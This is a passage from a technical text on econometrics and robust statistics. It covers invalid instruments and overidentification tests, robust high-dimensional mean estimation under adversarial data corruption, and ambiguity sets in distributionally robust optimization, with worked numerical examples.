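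The instrumental estimate was larger in magnitude than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times as large in 24. This is surprising because researchers usually turn to instruments when they fear that ordinary regression exaggerates an effect. They said they believed it understated the effect in only 21 percent of the studies.

In 12 of the designs, the instrument came from a randomized experiment. A typical instrument of this kind is a random offer of a treatment that some people decline. Random assignment rules out confounding and makes a direct effect less likely, so these designs serve as a comparison group.

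| | Experimental (12 designs) | Observational (58 designs) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental estimate larger than ordinary one | 100% | 97% |
| More than five times as large | 25% | 36% |
| More than ten times as large | 0% | 21% |
| Median ratio | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Original result not significant at the 5% level | 25% | 7% |

The instrumental estimate was larger in all 12 experiments, so a larger estimate alone is not a sign of a bad instrument. Lal and colleagues put more weight on how the ratio changes with the instrument's strength. In the observational studies, the ratio was higher where the instrument was weaker, as the γ/π formula predicts if direct effects are common. In the experiments they found no clear relation, but 12 designs are too few to rule one out. They conclude that the main cause is probably a combination of weak instruments and failures of exogeneity, but say they cannot identify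 which estimates are wrong.

They also consider three other explanations, of which publication bias is the hardest to dismiss. The standard error of the instrumental estimate was typically 3.8 times that of the ordinary estimate, so an instrumental estimate has to exceed about 7.4 ordinary standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.96 for ordinary regression. If journals mostly publish significant results, published instrumental estimates will be large even when every instrument is valid. The standard error also grows in proportion to 1/corr(z, d), the same factor that magnifies a direct effect, so publication bias predicts the same relation with instrument strength as invalid instruments do. It could also explain the contrast with experiments, since a quarter of the experimental results were published without being significant, against 7 percent of the observational ones. Lal and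 colleagues treat publication bias as making the problem worse, but their data do not separate its effect from that of invalid instruments.

The gaps could also arise because effects vary between people. An instrumental estimate measures the effect among people whose behaviour the instrument changes, such as students who take up tutoring only because a centre is close. If they benefit more than others, the estimate will be larger without being wrong. About 30 percent of the studies mentioned this possibility. Lal and colleagues calculated that effects would have to vary by an implausibly large amount for this variation alone to produce the gaps.

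Measurement error could also contribute. Random mistakes in recording the cause pull the ordinary estimate towards zero, and an instrument can correct for this. Lal and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because only four articles gave measurement error as a reason for using an instrument. This is weak evidence, since the error may be present even if nobody mentioned it. Their better argument is that the relation with instrument strength was even stronger among studies whose ordinary estimates were significant and were part of the main findings. Ordinary estimates that measurement error had pulled close to zero would seldom be in that group.

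### Doubts about the standard errors

Lal and colleagues also recomputed how often the 70 designs failed to reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 5% level. The original articles failed to reject it in 7 cases, and the Anderson–Rubin test failed to reject it in 12. For each candidate value of τ, this test computes y − τd and checks whether the instrument still predicts it, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero. Two versions of the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data, failed to reject it in 13 and 19 cases. Young (2022) similarly found that instrumental estimates are more sensitive to outliers than ordinary ones and that conventional tests understate the uncertainty of instrumental estimates.

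Econometricians disagree about how strong an instrument has to be for conventional tests to be reliable. Lee and colleagues (2022) calculated that with a single instrument, F has to reach 104.7 to guarantee that a 5% test wrongly rejects no more than 5% of the time. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) argues that studies of the returns to education need an F of at least 50, and recommends the Anderson–Rubin test even when instruments are strong. Angrist and Kolesár (2023), however, argue that conventional methods are reliable when there is one instrument for one cause and the errors are independent across observations. They also argue that weak instruments do most harm in models with many instruments.

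Their defence is relevant to most of the replicated work, since 54 of the 70 designs used a single instrument. It does not extend to the studies that used clustered data, such as voters grouped by district. Both sides of the dispute also assume exogeneity. In the tutoring example, the estimate based on nearness is off by 0.5 even though nearness has an F of about 100, twice the stricter guide's threshold for education studies.

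### Weather as an instrument

People cannot control the weather, so using it as an instrument helps with confounding, but weather may still affect an outcome through several paths. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, searches the existing literature for such paths. If one study uses rain as an instrument for income and another uses it as an instrument for election results, together they imply that rain affects both. Each variable is therefore a possible path through which rain could violate the exclusion restriction in the other study.

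Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of this kind. A link between rain and another variable matters only if that variable also affects the outcome being studied, and by enough to change the result, so 194 is not a count of refuted studies. The count also depends on how widely one searches. An earlier draft, which the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses, listed 137. Mellon therefore added a sensitivity analysis and found that direct effects of a plausible size would often overturn published results.

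Research on civil war shows how difficult it is to rule out even one other route from an instrument to the outcome. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall as an instrument for income in African countries where most people depend on farming. They recognized that rain might also affect fighting by making roads impassable, but found no effect of rainfall on the extent of usable roads. A writer on the World Bank's Development Impact blog called this evidence suggestive but not definitive, having worked in Zambia, where a season of heavy rain can cut off whole districts for months.

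Heather Sarsons tested the assumption more directly in India, using districts downstream of dams, where income depends much less on rainfall. If rain caused conflict only through income, it should have had little effect on conflict in these districts, but rainfall still predicted riots there.

The same idea can sometimes correct an estimate as well as test it. In the tutoring example, suppose the researcher finds students who live near the site of a planned centre that has not yet opened, and nearness has a covariance of 0.05 with their scores. Nearness cannot change how much tutoring these students get, so this covariance must come from a direct effect. Subtracting 0.05 from the original 0.08 and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.3, the true effect. Lal and colleagues recommend this check where a suitable group exists. The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in both groups, which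 would be false if, for example, the planned site had no library next door.

### Testing surplus moment conditions

A researcher who has more instruments than causes can run the J-test from the previous section. The J-statistic is the sample size times the weighted sum of squared moments at the estimate. If all the conditions hold, the statistic follows a known distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus conditions.

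At the tutoring estimate of 0.64, the two sample moments are 0.016 and −0.008. With 10,000 students, J is

10,000 · (0.016² + 0.008²) = 3.2.

The 5% critical value for one surplus moment condition is 3.84, so the test does not reject the model, but the estimate is more than seven standard errors from the true effect.

The model passes partly because there is too little data. With 40,000 students and the same covariances, J would be 12.8 and the test would reject. The model also passes because the test cannot detect an error that the instruments share, as in the example of the two surveys. The estimate from nearness is off by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the estimate from the discount by 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, so only the difference of 0.2 counts against the model. Instruments chosen for similar reasons are likely to have similar flaws.

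Andrews and colleagues describe a case where even a rich set of testable restrictions fails to reveal a problem. Suppose a treatment reaches only people whose benefit from it lies on one side of the median. The data can fit a model of random assignment perfectly, but they don't show how the other half would have responded, so the average effect is unknown. Andrews and colleagues also suggest that few economists expect their models to hold exactly. A researcher who doesn't expect this would interpret a passed J-test as a sign of too little data.

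A rejection is also ambiguous, because the J-test assumes that tutoring has the same effect on everyone. If tutoring helps some students more than others, and the discount attracts different students from those who respond to nearness, the two instruments will give different estimates even if both are valid, and the test can reject for that reason. Under further conditions, two-stage least squares then estimates a weighted average of the different effects, which may still be useful.

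### Estimation after the model has failed

Once the conditions conflict, the weights determine what the researcher is estimating. In the survey of GMM papers described earlier, Andrews and colleagues found that 14 of the 22 papers with surplus conditions reported no results with the textbook efficient weights. Seven of these used weights the researchers chose themselves, often based on knowledge of the subject. Six gave every moment a weight of one. The effect of equal weights depends on the units, because recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its squared moment a million times larger. Andrews and colleagues consider such choices reasonable if the model is only an approximation, but they want researchers to explain them.

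Kang (2026), in *Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification*, studies how precisely one could estimate the pseudo-parameter that a given set of weights leads to. When the model is false, random variation in the slopes of the moments adds to the sampling error, and the usual GMM estimator uses the information in those slopes inefficiently. In two studies of the returns to schooling, Kang's best attainable standard error was about 3 to 18 percent smaller than the robust one. Reaching it would require knowing the true size of the violations, so Kang proposes it mainly as a benchmark. The method estimates the pseudo-parameter more precisely but does not bring it closer to the causal effect.

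Kline's correction for exchangeable violations, introduced in the previous section, does target the causal effect. Kline applied it to Angrist and Krueger's question, using data on 486,926 men born in the 1940s. Each of the 51 instruments marks men born after the first quarter of the year in a particular state (counting the District of Columbia). For each state, Kline computed the gaps in schooling and wages between these men and those born in the first quarter.

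If season of birth affects wages only through schooling, a plot of each state's wage gap against its schooling gap should show points scattered around a line through the origin, and the slope is the return to a year of school. A direct effect on wages common to all states would shift the whole line up or down, so the intercept measures the size of that effect.

| Controls, in addition to state of birth | Ordinary regression | Two-stage least squares | J-test p-value | Kline's bias-corrected estimate |
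|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.05 | 0.088 |
| Age | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.61 | 0.111 |
| Personal characteristics | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.068 |
| Personal characteristics and age | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.65 | 0.093 |

The two-stage estimates range from under 4 percent to 14 percent per year of schooling, depending on the controls. The J-test does not reject any of the four models at the 5% level, and its p-values are highest for the two models with age controls. In the model that controls for age alone, the line's intercept is 0.0055 with a standard error of 0.0023, so men born later in the year seem to earn about half a percent more for reasons other than their schooling. The J-test can easily miss a small shift that all the states share, because its power is spread over 50 surplus conditions.

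In the same model, the correction reduces the estimated return by three percentage points. A direct effect of about half a percent is enough because season of birth changes schooling so little. The direction also makes sense. Men born later in the year are younger and less experienced, which lowers their wages if the model leaves out age. Once the model includes age, the remaining effect is positive, as Buckles and Hungerman's findings about family background would suggest.

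The corrected estimates are imprecise. With age controls alone, the standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.032, about the size of the correction. Kline also tested whether the violations varied with region or with the number of men in each state, as they might if exchangeability were false, and found no sign that they did. This test cannot detect violations that are exactly proportional to the schooling gaps, because those are indistinguishable from a change in the return to schooling.

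Kline's simulations, which use 40 instruments and 10,000 observations, show when the bias correction helps. In the baseline case, where the direct effects are positive on average, a conventional 5% test rejected the true value 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the bias-corrected test. With an average direct effect twice as large, the correction cut the root mean squared error from 0.46 to 0.25. When the direct effects varied but averaged zero, the correction raised that error from 0.19 to 0.26, because it had to estimate a shift that was zero. The J-statistic did little to distinguish this last case from the baseline, averaging 89 and 91 respectively, both well above the critical value of 55.

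## Estimation when part of the data is corrupted

In the tutoring example every record was accurate, and the errors came from false moment conditions. Records can also be wrong, because a clerk misplaces a decimal point, a sensor breaks or someone inserts false entries on purpose. Robust statistics keeps two assumptions about such data: at most a share ε of it is corrupt, and the rest comes from a distribution whose moments stay within a known bound. The corrupt records can take any values, as if an adversary had chosen them.

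### Single outliers and the breakdown point

Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the good distribution, whose mean we want, and Q is arbitrary. Huber took P to be normal, while later work often assumes only that its variance is at most some number σ². Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger model in which the adversary inspects all n observations and replaces up to εn of them. This adversary can remove good data as well as add bad data.

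A single corrupted value can move the mean by any amount, because changing one of n observations by t changes the mean by t/n. Guilford Press' *Density of the Earth* lists 29 measurements of the earth's density that Henry Cavendish published in 1798, in multiples of the density of water. Their mean is 5.42 and their median is 5.46. If a clerk copied the first value as 55 instead of 5.5, the mean would rise to 7.13 and the median would stay the same.

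The breakdown point of an estimator is the share of the data that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one observation is enough. A trimmed mean drops the same share of the values at each end and averages the rest, so with 10 percent trimming its breakdown point is about 10 percent. The median has a breakdown point of 50 percent. No estimator can reliably withstand more, because an adversary who controls half the data can add a copy of the good data shifted by a large amount. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) points out that nobody could then tell which copy is the original.

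Hampel (1997), in *Is statistics too difficult?*, credits the breakdown point with clarifying how rules for rejecting outliers behave. One common rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a share ε of the data sits together far from the rest, it inflates the standard deviation, so the cluster lies at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean. This limit is three when ε is 10 percent, so the rule never rejects a cluster that makes up a tenth or more of the data, however far away it is.

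Corruption below the breakdown point still causes some error. If the good data are normal with standard deviation 1 and the adversary places a tenth of the data far to the right, the median moves up by 0.14, its worst-case bias at that level of corruption.

### Why many dimensions are harder

Modern datasets often contain thousands of numbers for each observation. Suppose there are d = 10,000 coordinates, the good data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and a fraction ε = 0.1 of the data is corrupted. An obvious approach is to apply a robust one-dimensional estimator to each coordinate separately.

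A comparison of a clean dataset with a corrupted one shows how this can fail. In the clean dataset, each coordinate of each observation equals 3.16 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, independently of the other coordinates. Each coordinate has a mean of 0.316, and the variance is 0.9 in every direction. In the corrupted dataset, every good observation is zero in all coordinates, so the good data have a mean of zero, but an adversary has set all 10,000 coordinates of a tenth of the observations to 3.16.

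A method that treats each coordinate separately must give the same estimate for both datasets, because in every column of both, a tenth of the entries are 3.16 and the rest are 0. If the estimate is correct for one dataset, it is off by 0.316 in every coordinate for the other, so its distance from that dataset's true mean is 0.316 · √10,000, or about 32.

The two datasets look quite different when we consider the coordinates together. In the corrupted dataset, the high values all occur in the same observations, so the variance along the diagonal (the direction in which all coordinates rise together) is about 9,000.

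Checking how far each observation lies from the centre would expose this adversary but not a more careful one. Normal data in d = 10,000 dimensions typically lie about √d = 100 from their mean. An adversary can place a tenth of the observations at that distance, all in the same direction, and shift the mean by 10 without any single observation looking unusual. Statisticians had long known estimators that resist this attack, such as the Tukey median, which uses the data's projections in every direction. But Diakonikolas and Kane note that the Tukey median is intractable to compute in general. Two groups found the first practical methods that avoid this problem in 2016.

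### The filter algorithm

One of these routes, filtering, looks for the direction in which the data vary too much. It has three steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the data, and find the direction of greatest variance.
2. If the variance in that direction is not much above the assumed bound, report the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each observation lies from the mean along that direction, remove or down-weight the most distant ones, and return to step 1.

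Variance is a useful signal because a small group of points can move the mean substantially only by lying far from it. Suppose a share ε of the data is corrupt and moves the mean by δ in some direction. The corrupt points must then lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 1 adds about 10 to a variance that should be at most 1. A shift of 0.32 adds only about 1, and smaller shifts may go unnoticed. Corrupt points that scatter in random directions may also go unnoticed, but the filter can leave them in because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

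The filter inevitably deletes some good data. In one version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, it removes each of the ε share of observations farthest out along the chosen direction with a probability proportional to its squared distance. On average, this removes at least as many corrupt observations as good ones. With probability at least two-thirds, the share of good data removed before the filter stops is therefore no more than a small multiple of ε.

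The resulting error is at most a constant times σ√ε, whatever the number of dimensions. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 0.32 in the example, compared with 32 for the coordinate-by-coordinate approach. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that filtering gets close to the best possible accuracy when the only assumption about the good data is a bound on their covariance. The number of observations needed is roughly proportional to d/ε, which is 100,000 in the example.

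No method can improve on an error of σ√ε by more than a constant factor. With only one coordinate, the clean and corrupted datasets above are identical but their true means differ by 0.316, so any estimate misses at least one of those means by at least 0.158.

### Resilience

Filtering works because the good data are what Steinhardt and colleagues call resilient: deleting any small share of the points barely moves their mean. Formally, a set is (ρ, ε)-resilient if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within ρ of the full set's mean.

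They explain its use with a game. Alice receives the good points, adds bad ones until they make up a share ε of the total, and hands everything to Bob, who has to estimate the mean of the good points. Bob looks for any resilient subset that contains a share 1 − ε of the points and reports its mean. If ε is 0.1, Bob's subset and the good set each contain 90 percent of the points, so they have at least 80 percent in common. Either set can therefore be reduced to the overlap by deleting at most a ninth of its points. If both sets are resilient to such deletions, this moves each mean by at most ρ, so Bob's answer is within 2ρ of the truth even if his subset contains some of Alice's bad points.

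A bound on the variance guarantees resilience. Put the mean of the good data at zero, and delete a share ε whose average in some direction is m. The remaining points must average −εm/(1 − ε), so the variance in that direction is at least εm²/(1 − ε). Since this cannot exceed σ², the deletion moves the mean by at most

σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

For a ninth of the data and σ = 1, the bound is 0.35, so Bob's error is at most 0.71. This shows the size of the constant omitted from the figure of 0.32.

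Bob's search would take exponential time. The filter instead looks for a set with bounded variance, which is easy to check and implies resilience. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) extends the overlap argument to other tasks, including linear regression.

Stronger assumptions about the good data reduce the error. With 1 percent corruption and σ = 1, the bound on the variance gives an error of about 0.1, again ignoring constants. A similar bound on the fourth moment reduces this to about 0.03, and assuming normal data with a known covariance reduces it to about 0.02. But these assumptions restrict rare values more tightly, and rare values are the hardest part of a distribution to check.

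Learnability can also depend on whether the adversary deletes data or only adds it. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) proves that any class of distributions that can be learned from clean data can also be learned, up to an error proportional to the corruption, when an adversary only adds points. This fails for some classes when the adversary removes points. In the paper's counterexample, each distribution places a noticeable share of its probability on one point that identifies the distribution. A learner can use that point to identify the distribution from clean data, but not after an adversary deletes every copy of it.

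### When the outliers are genuine

Suppose that 5 percent of cases really have a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 0, as might happen with hospital bills if a few patients account for all the spending. The true mean is 0.5 and the variance is 4.75. A filter that allows for 5 percent corruption and assumes a variance of at most 1 will detect too much variance, delete those cases and return a mean of 0. The remaining data have no variance, so they pass the final check.

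If the good data did have a variance of at most 1, the filter would correctly delete these cases. The numbers are the same whether the tens are real bills or typing errors, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two.

The error grows in proportion to the violation. If σ = 1, deleting 5 percent of the good data can move the mean by at most 0.23, but with the true variance of 4.75 that limit is exactly 0.5. A researcher who assumes half the true standard deviation therefore risks about twice the error they expect. The error has no upper limit. If the large bills were 100 instead of 10, the true mean would be 5 and the filter would still return 0.

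Raising the assumed variance to 4.75 would protect the minority, but the filter would also keep a group of false tens. Some robust training methods even give extra weight to the examples that a model fits worst, which helps neglected groups but magnifies the effect of outliers. Researchers can at least inspect what the filter deleted, and they should compare the amount with what they expected. If they assumed that 1 percent of the data was corrupt and the filter removed 5 percent, at least one of their assumptions is probably false.

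### Historical measurements

Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested 11 estimators on 20 sets of old measurements of quantities whose true values are now well known. The data came from work on the sun's parallax in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. Lightly trimmed means did somewhat better than the ordinary mean, but the ordinary mean compared well with many of the newer robust estimators.

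Robust estimates can differ very little from the mean, as they do for Cavendish's data. Dropping the three lowest and three highest values raises the mean from 5.42 to 5.46, which is also the median. The modern value is about 5.51, so trimming removes nearly half of the error, but the improvement of 0.04 is smaller than the mean's standard error of 0.06. If the apparatus made every reading slightly too low, no robust estimator could correct the error, because it would affect all the data and not just a minority.

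The 20 sets are also not all independent. According to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*, five of them come from Albert Michelson's 1879 measurements of the speed of light, which Stigler split into sets of 20 for convenience. Any systematic error in that experiment could therefore affect all five comparisons.

Light trimming also does well in theory. The survey *Robust Estimation* considers normal data in which up to a tenth of the values have three times the usual spread. The mean's efficiency, a measure of how well it uses the data, falls to about 70 percent, while a 6 percent trimmed mean stays above about 95 percent. Because this simple remedy was available, there was little need for more elaborate estimators of a single average. Hampel later complained that large software packages included a ridiculous number of these, most of them superfluous, but left out robust regression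 methods that people badly needed.

### Tests in high dimensions

The case for newer methods is stronger in high dimensions, where trimming each coordinate can fail badly. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for their own filter on synthetic and real data in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested a range of methods with far fewer observations than the theory requires. The table gives the average distance from the true mean for normal data in 500 dimensions with 10 percent corruption. Entropy scoring is a variant of the filter that scores each observation in many directions at once.

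| Method | Error, 500 observations | Error, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Original filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter with adjusted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Original entropy scoring | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Entropy scoring with adjusted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The original filter was more than five times worse than ignoring the corruption. When the number of dimensions d equals the number of observations n, the largest variance in any direction of a clean sample is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. The filter treated any variance above 1.69 as a sign of corruption, so it kept deleting data until very little remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced this threshold with one that depends on d/n. The adjusted methods removed almost all the error that corruption had added, since even the mean of the clean observations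 alone would have an error of about 1.05 with 500 observations and 1.67 with 200.

They also tested the methods on data that no simple formula describes. They collected 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean an area of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into an embedding, a list of 384 to 768 numbers that represents its meaning in context. On the farmland sentences alone, no method clearly beat the ordinary mean, and even the adjusted filter did much worse. That filter assumes that the data vary equally in all directions after rescaling, which may not be true of embeddings.

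When Anderson and Phillips mixed in embeddings of the word's other meaning as corruption, the adjusted filter again failed badly. Entropy scoring came close to the mean of the farmland embeddings only when an extra rule stopped it after it had deleted twice the expected share of corrupt data. Without this rule, it did worse than the ordinary mean.

Two simpler methods also did well on the mixed sentences. Median of means splits the data into ten groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages in each coordinate. It clearly beat the ordinary mean with all four language models. The second method makes a rough estimate from half the data, discards the points in the other half that lie farthest from it, and averages the rest. It roughly matched entropy scoring on three of the four models. Neither did as well in a test on 100 word embeddings from an older model, where entropy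 scoring still beat the ordinary mean.

These tests used real embeddings, but Anderson and Phillips added the corruption themselves and gave the algorithms the share of corrupted data. In practice, a researcher has to guess this share. The best methods were not very sensitive to the guess, as long as it was at least as large as the true share.

A further test resembles the example of the hospital bills. The good data came from three equally large normal groups with different centres, and the corrupted data formed a fourth cluster. The adjusted filter became much less accurate as the share of corruption rose, although this had not happened with a single normal group. Anderson and Phillips suggest that the filter may have deleted one of the three good groups. Median of means, which relies less on the shape of the good data, lost less accuracy.

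## Distributionally robust optimization and its ambiguity sets

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects a model against a change in distribution between training and use, whereas robust statistics protects an estimate from bad records in the training data. The designer specifies an ambiguity set of distributions that might arise in use and chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk over that set.

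### A game against an adversary

DRO is a game with two moves. The designer picks a model θ. An imaginary adversary, who knows θ, then picks the distribution Q in the ambiguity set U that makes the model's risk highest. The designer anticipates this and solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ],

where ℓ(θ; Z) is the loss on an example Z. The retained assumption is that the distribution the model really meets lies in U. If it does, the model's risk cannot exceed the value of the game. Training data alone cannot confirm this assumption, because it concerns data that nobody has collected yet.

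*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimizes the average loss under it. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and minimizes the loss in the worst outcome the designer considers possible. DRO reduces to stochastic programming when its ambiguity set contains a single distribution, and to robust optimization when the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

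The adversary has infinitely many distributions to search, so designers instead solve the dual of its problem, which minimizes over a few numbers called multipliers, attached to the constraints that define U. Any valid multipliers give an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and under mild conditions the lowest such bound equals the worst-case risk. The multipliers also show how fast the bound rises when a constraint is violated, much as the sensitivity formula does for moment conditions.

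### Fixed moments

The simplest moment set contains every distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

U = {Q : E_Q[Z] = μ, E_Q[(Z − μ)²] = σ²}.

The dual uses quadratics a + bz + cz² that are at least as large as the loss at every z. The average of any such quadratic is at least the average loss and depends only on the mean and variance of z. The worst-case risk is the smallest of these averages.

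Suppose Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and we want to bound the probability that Z is at least 5. This probability is the expected value of a loss that is 1 if z ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. The quadratic ((5z + 1)/26)² is never below this loss, because it is never negative and is at least 1 when z ≥ 5. Its expected value is (25 · 1 + 1)/676 = 1/26, so the probability is at most 1/26, or about 3.8%. Z attains this bound if it equals 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 otherwise. If Z is normal, the probability is about 3 in 10 million.

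If the variance is really 4, the chance of reaching 5 can be as high as 4/29, or 14%. The same quadratic shows this sensitivity, because its average rises by 25/676, or 3.7 percentage points, for each extra unit of variance. The bound computed from the wrong variance would still hold for a normal variable with variance 4, which reaches 5 only 0.6% of the time. Because a moment set includes such extreme distributions, its bound often holds despite a modest error in the variance, but the designer cannot rely on this.

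Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, each unsold item costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4. Ordering 115 minimizes the worst-case average cost, which is 40 and occurs when demand is 140 with probability 0.2 and 90 otherwise. If demand were normal, the best order would be about 117 and the average cost about 28. The two orders are nearly the same, so here DRO mainly changes the cost that the seller can guarantee. If the standard deviation were really 40, the average cost of ordering 115 could reach 84.

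Since the moments usually come from data, Delage and Ye (2010) allow for errors in them. Given an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

(E_Q[Z] − μ̂)′ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_Q[Z] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E_Q[(Z − μ̂)(Z − μ̂)′] ≼ γ₂Σ̂.

The first condition limits how far the true mean can be from the estimate. The second caps the mean squared distance from μ̂ in every direction at γ₂ times the estimated variance. In the example above, γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 4 would give the bound of 14%. Delage and Ye show how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the distribution that generated the sample with any desired confidence. That confidence accounts for sampling error, but not for a shift in the distribution after the sample was taken.

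A moment set excludes any distribution whose mean or variance falls outside the stated limits, including those so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. It still includes distributions that ample data would rule out, such as demand that is always either 90 or 140, and Kuhn and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to sets centred on the observed data.

### Bounded divergence from the training distribution

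A divergence measures how much an adversary must reweight the training distribution P to turn it into Q. If r(z) is the weight on example z, meaning its probability under Q divided by its probability under P, the set is

U = {Q : E_P[f(r(Z))] ≤ ρ},

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the dual form

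min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η + λρ + λE_P[f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] },

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. The number λ is the price of divergence.

A limiting case is easier to interpret. If no example's weight may exceed 1/α, the adversary can pick any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The worst-case risk is the average loss of the worst such subpopulation, and its dual is

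min over η of { η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α }.

Suppose 90% of examples have a loss of 0.1 and 10% have a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.29. The worst 20% consists of all the examples with a loss of 2 and an equal number with a loss of 0.1, so its average is 1.05. The dual gives the same answer at η = 0.1, since 0.1 + (0.1 · 1.9)/0.2 = 1.05. If examples with a loss of 2 make up 80% of the cases in use, the risk is 1.62, which exceeds the bound of 1.05.

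A more serious limitation is that reweighting cannot produce a case that never occurs under P, so no radius ρ would include a shift to such cases. In the earlier example of y = x², with training data between 0 and 1, the most cautious designer would choose the line x − 1/8. Its error is never larger than 1/8 on that range, so its mean squared error is at most 1/64 under every possible reweighting. When x lies between 1 and 2, its mean squared error is 1.26, about 80 times the bound and only slightly better than the 1.34 of ordinary least squares.

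*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) covers generalized divergence sets that can include cases absent from the training data. For some of these sets, once the radius is large enough, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible outcome, so the training data no longer affect the bound.

The set can also be too broad, because the adversary may reweight the noise as well as the inputs. Suppose the noise in a linear regression is +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Ordinary least squares finds the true line. A designer who guards against the worst 20% would add 4 to every prediction, which makes every error 5 in size. The average squared loss of the worst 20% falls from 41 to 25, but the ordinary average rises from 9 to 25. If only the distribution of x changes when the model is used, adding 4 makes the predictions worse. Duchi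 and Namkoong show that the robust regression weights equal the true ones when the model is well specified and the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

The radius has two uses in this literature. A radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n protects against sampling error but gives no lasting protection against distribution shift. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed to protect against shift. This makes estimation harder, because the worst-case risk depends mainly on the few hardest examples. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for some divergences no method can learn as fast as ERM normally does. They leave open how to choose f and ρ in general, and suggest testing candidate values on deliberately uneven splits of the training data.

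### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Each way of moving it pairs every starting point z with an end point z′, and the distance d(P, Q) is the lowest average of ‖z − z′‖ over all such pairings. The ambiguity set contains every Q with d(P, Q) ≤ r. With n training examples, the dual form is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖] }.

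The adversary moves each example zᵢ to the point that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance moved.

Unlike the reweighting adversary, this one can create new cases. In the example of y = x², shifting each x to x + 1 and its outcome from x² to (x + 1)² moves the points an average distance of 2.25, so a set with a radius of 2.3 includes the shifted distribution. For absolute errors and a line with slope w, the dual simplifies to the average training error plus r√(1 + w²). For the least-squares line x − 1/6, the bound is 3.3, while the average error after the shift is 1.0. The bound is correct but loose because the set also includes distributions in which every outcome rises by 2.3 while x stays the same. The formula also has the form of regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties can be interpreted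 this way.

Squared errors would make the bound infinite. An adversary who can move the data by an average distance of r can instead move a share s of it by r/s, which adds about r²/s to the average squared error, and this grows without limit as s shrinks. Designers therefore restrict the possible outcomes, use a loss that grows no faster than distance, or measure distance in a way that gives long moves more weight.

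A Wasserstein set excludes shifts that move the data by more than r on average. Whether this limit makes sense depends on how distance is measured. Two photographs of the same street, at noon and at dusk, may differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two different streets at noon. A radius large enough to cover a change in lighting could then also cover changes the designer considers absurd.

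### Mixtures of known groups

If the training data come from known groups, such as hospitals or regions, the designer can let the adversary change only their shares:

U = {Σ w_g P_g : w_g ≥ 0, Σ w_g = 1},

where P_g is the distribution within group g. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst-case risk is simply the risk of the worst group. In the dual form, the designer looks for the smallest number t that is at least as large as every group's risk.

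Suppose the data with an average loss of 0.29 come from two clinics. The larger clinic supplies 80% of the patients and has an average loss of 0.2, while the smaller clinic's average is 0.65. The group bound is therefore 0.65, which is lower than the 1.05 for the worst 20% of patients because the adversary can no longer select the hardest patients from both clinics.

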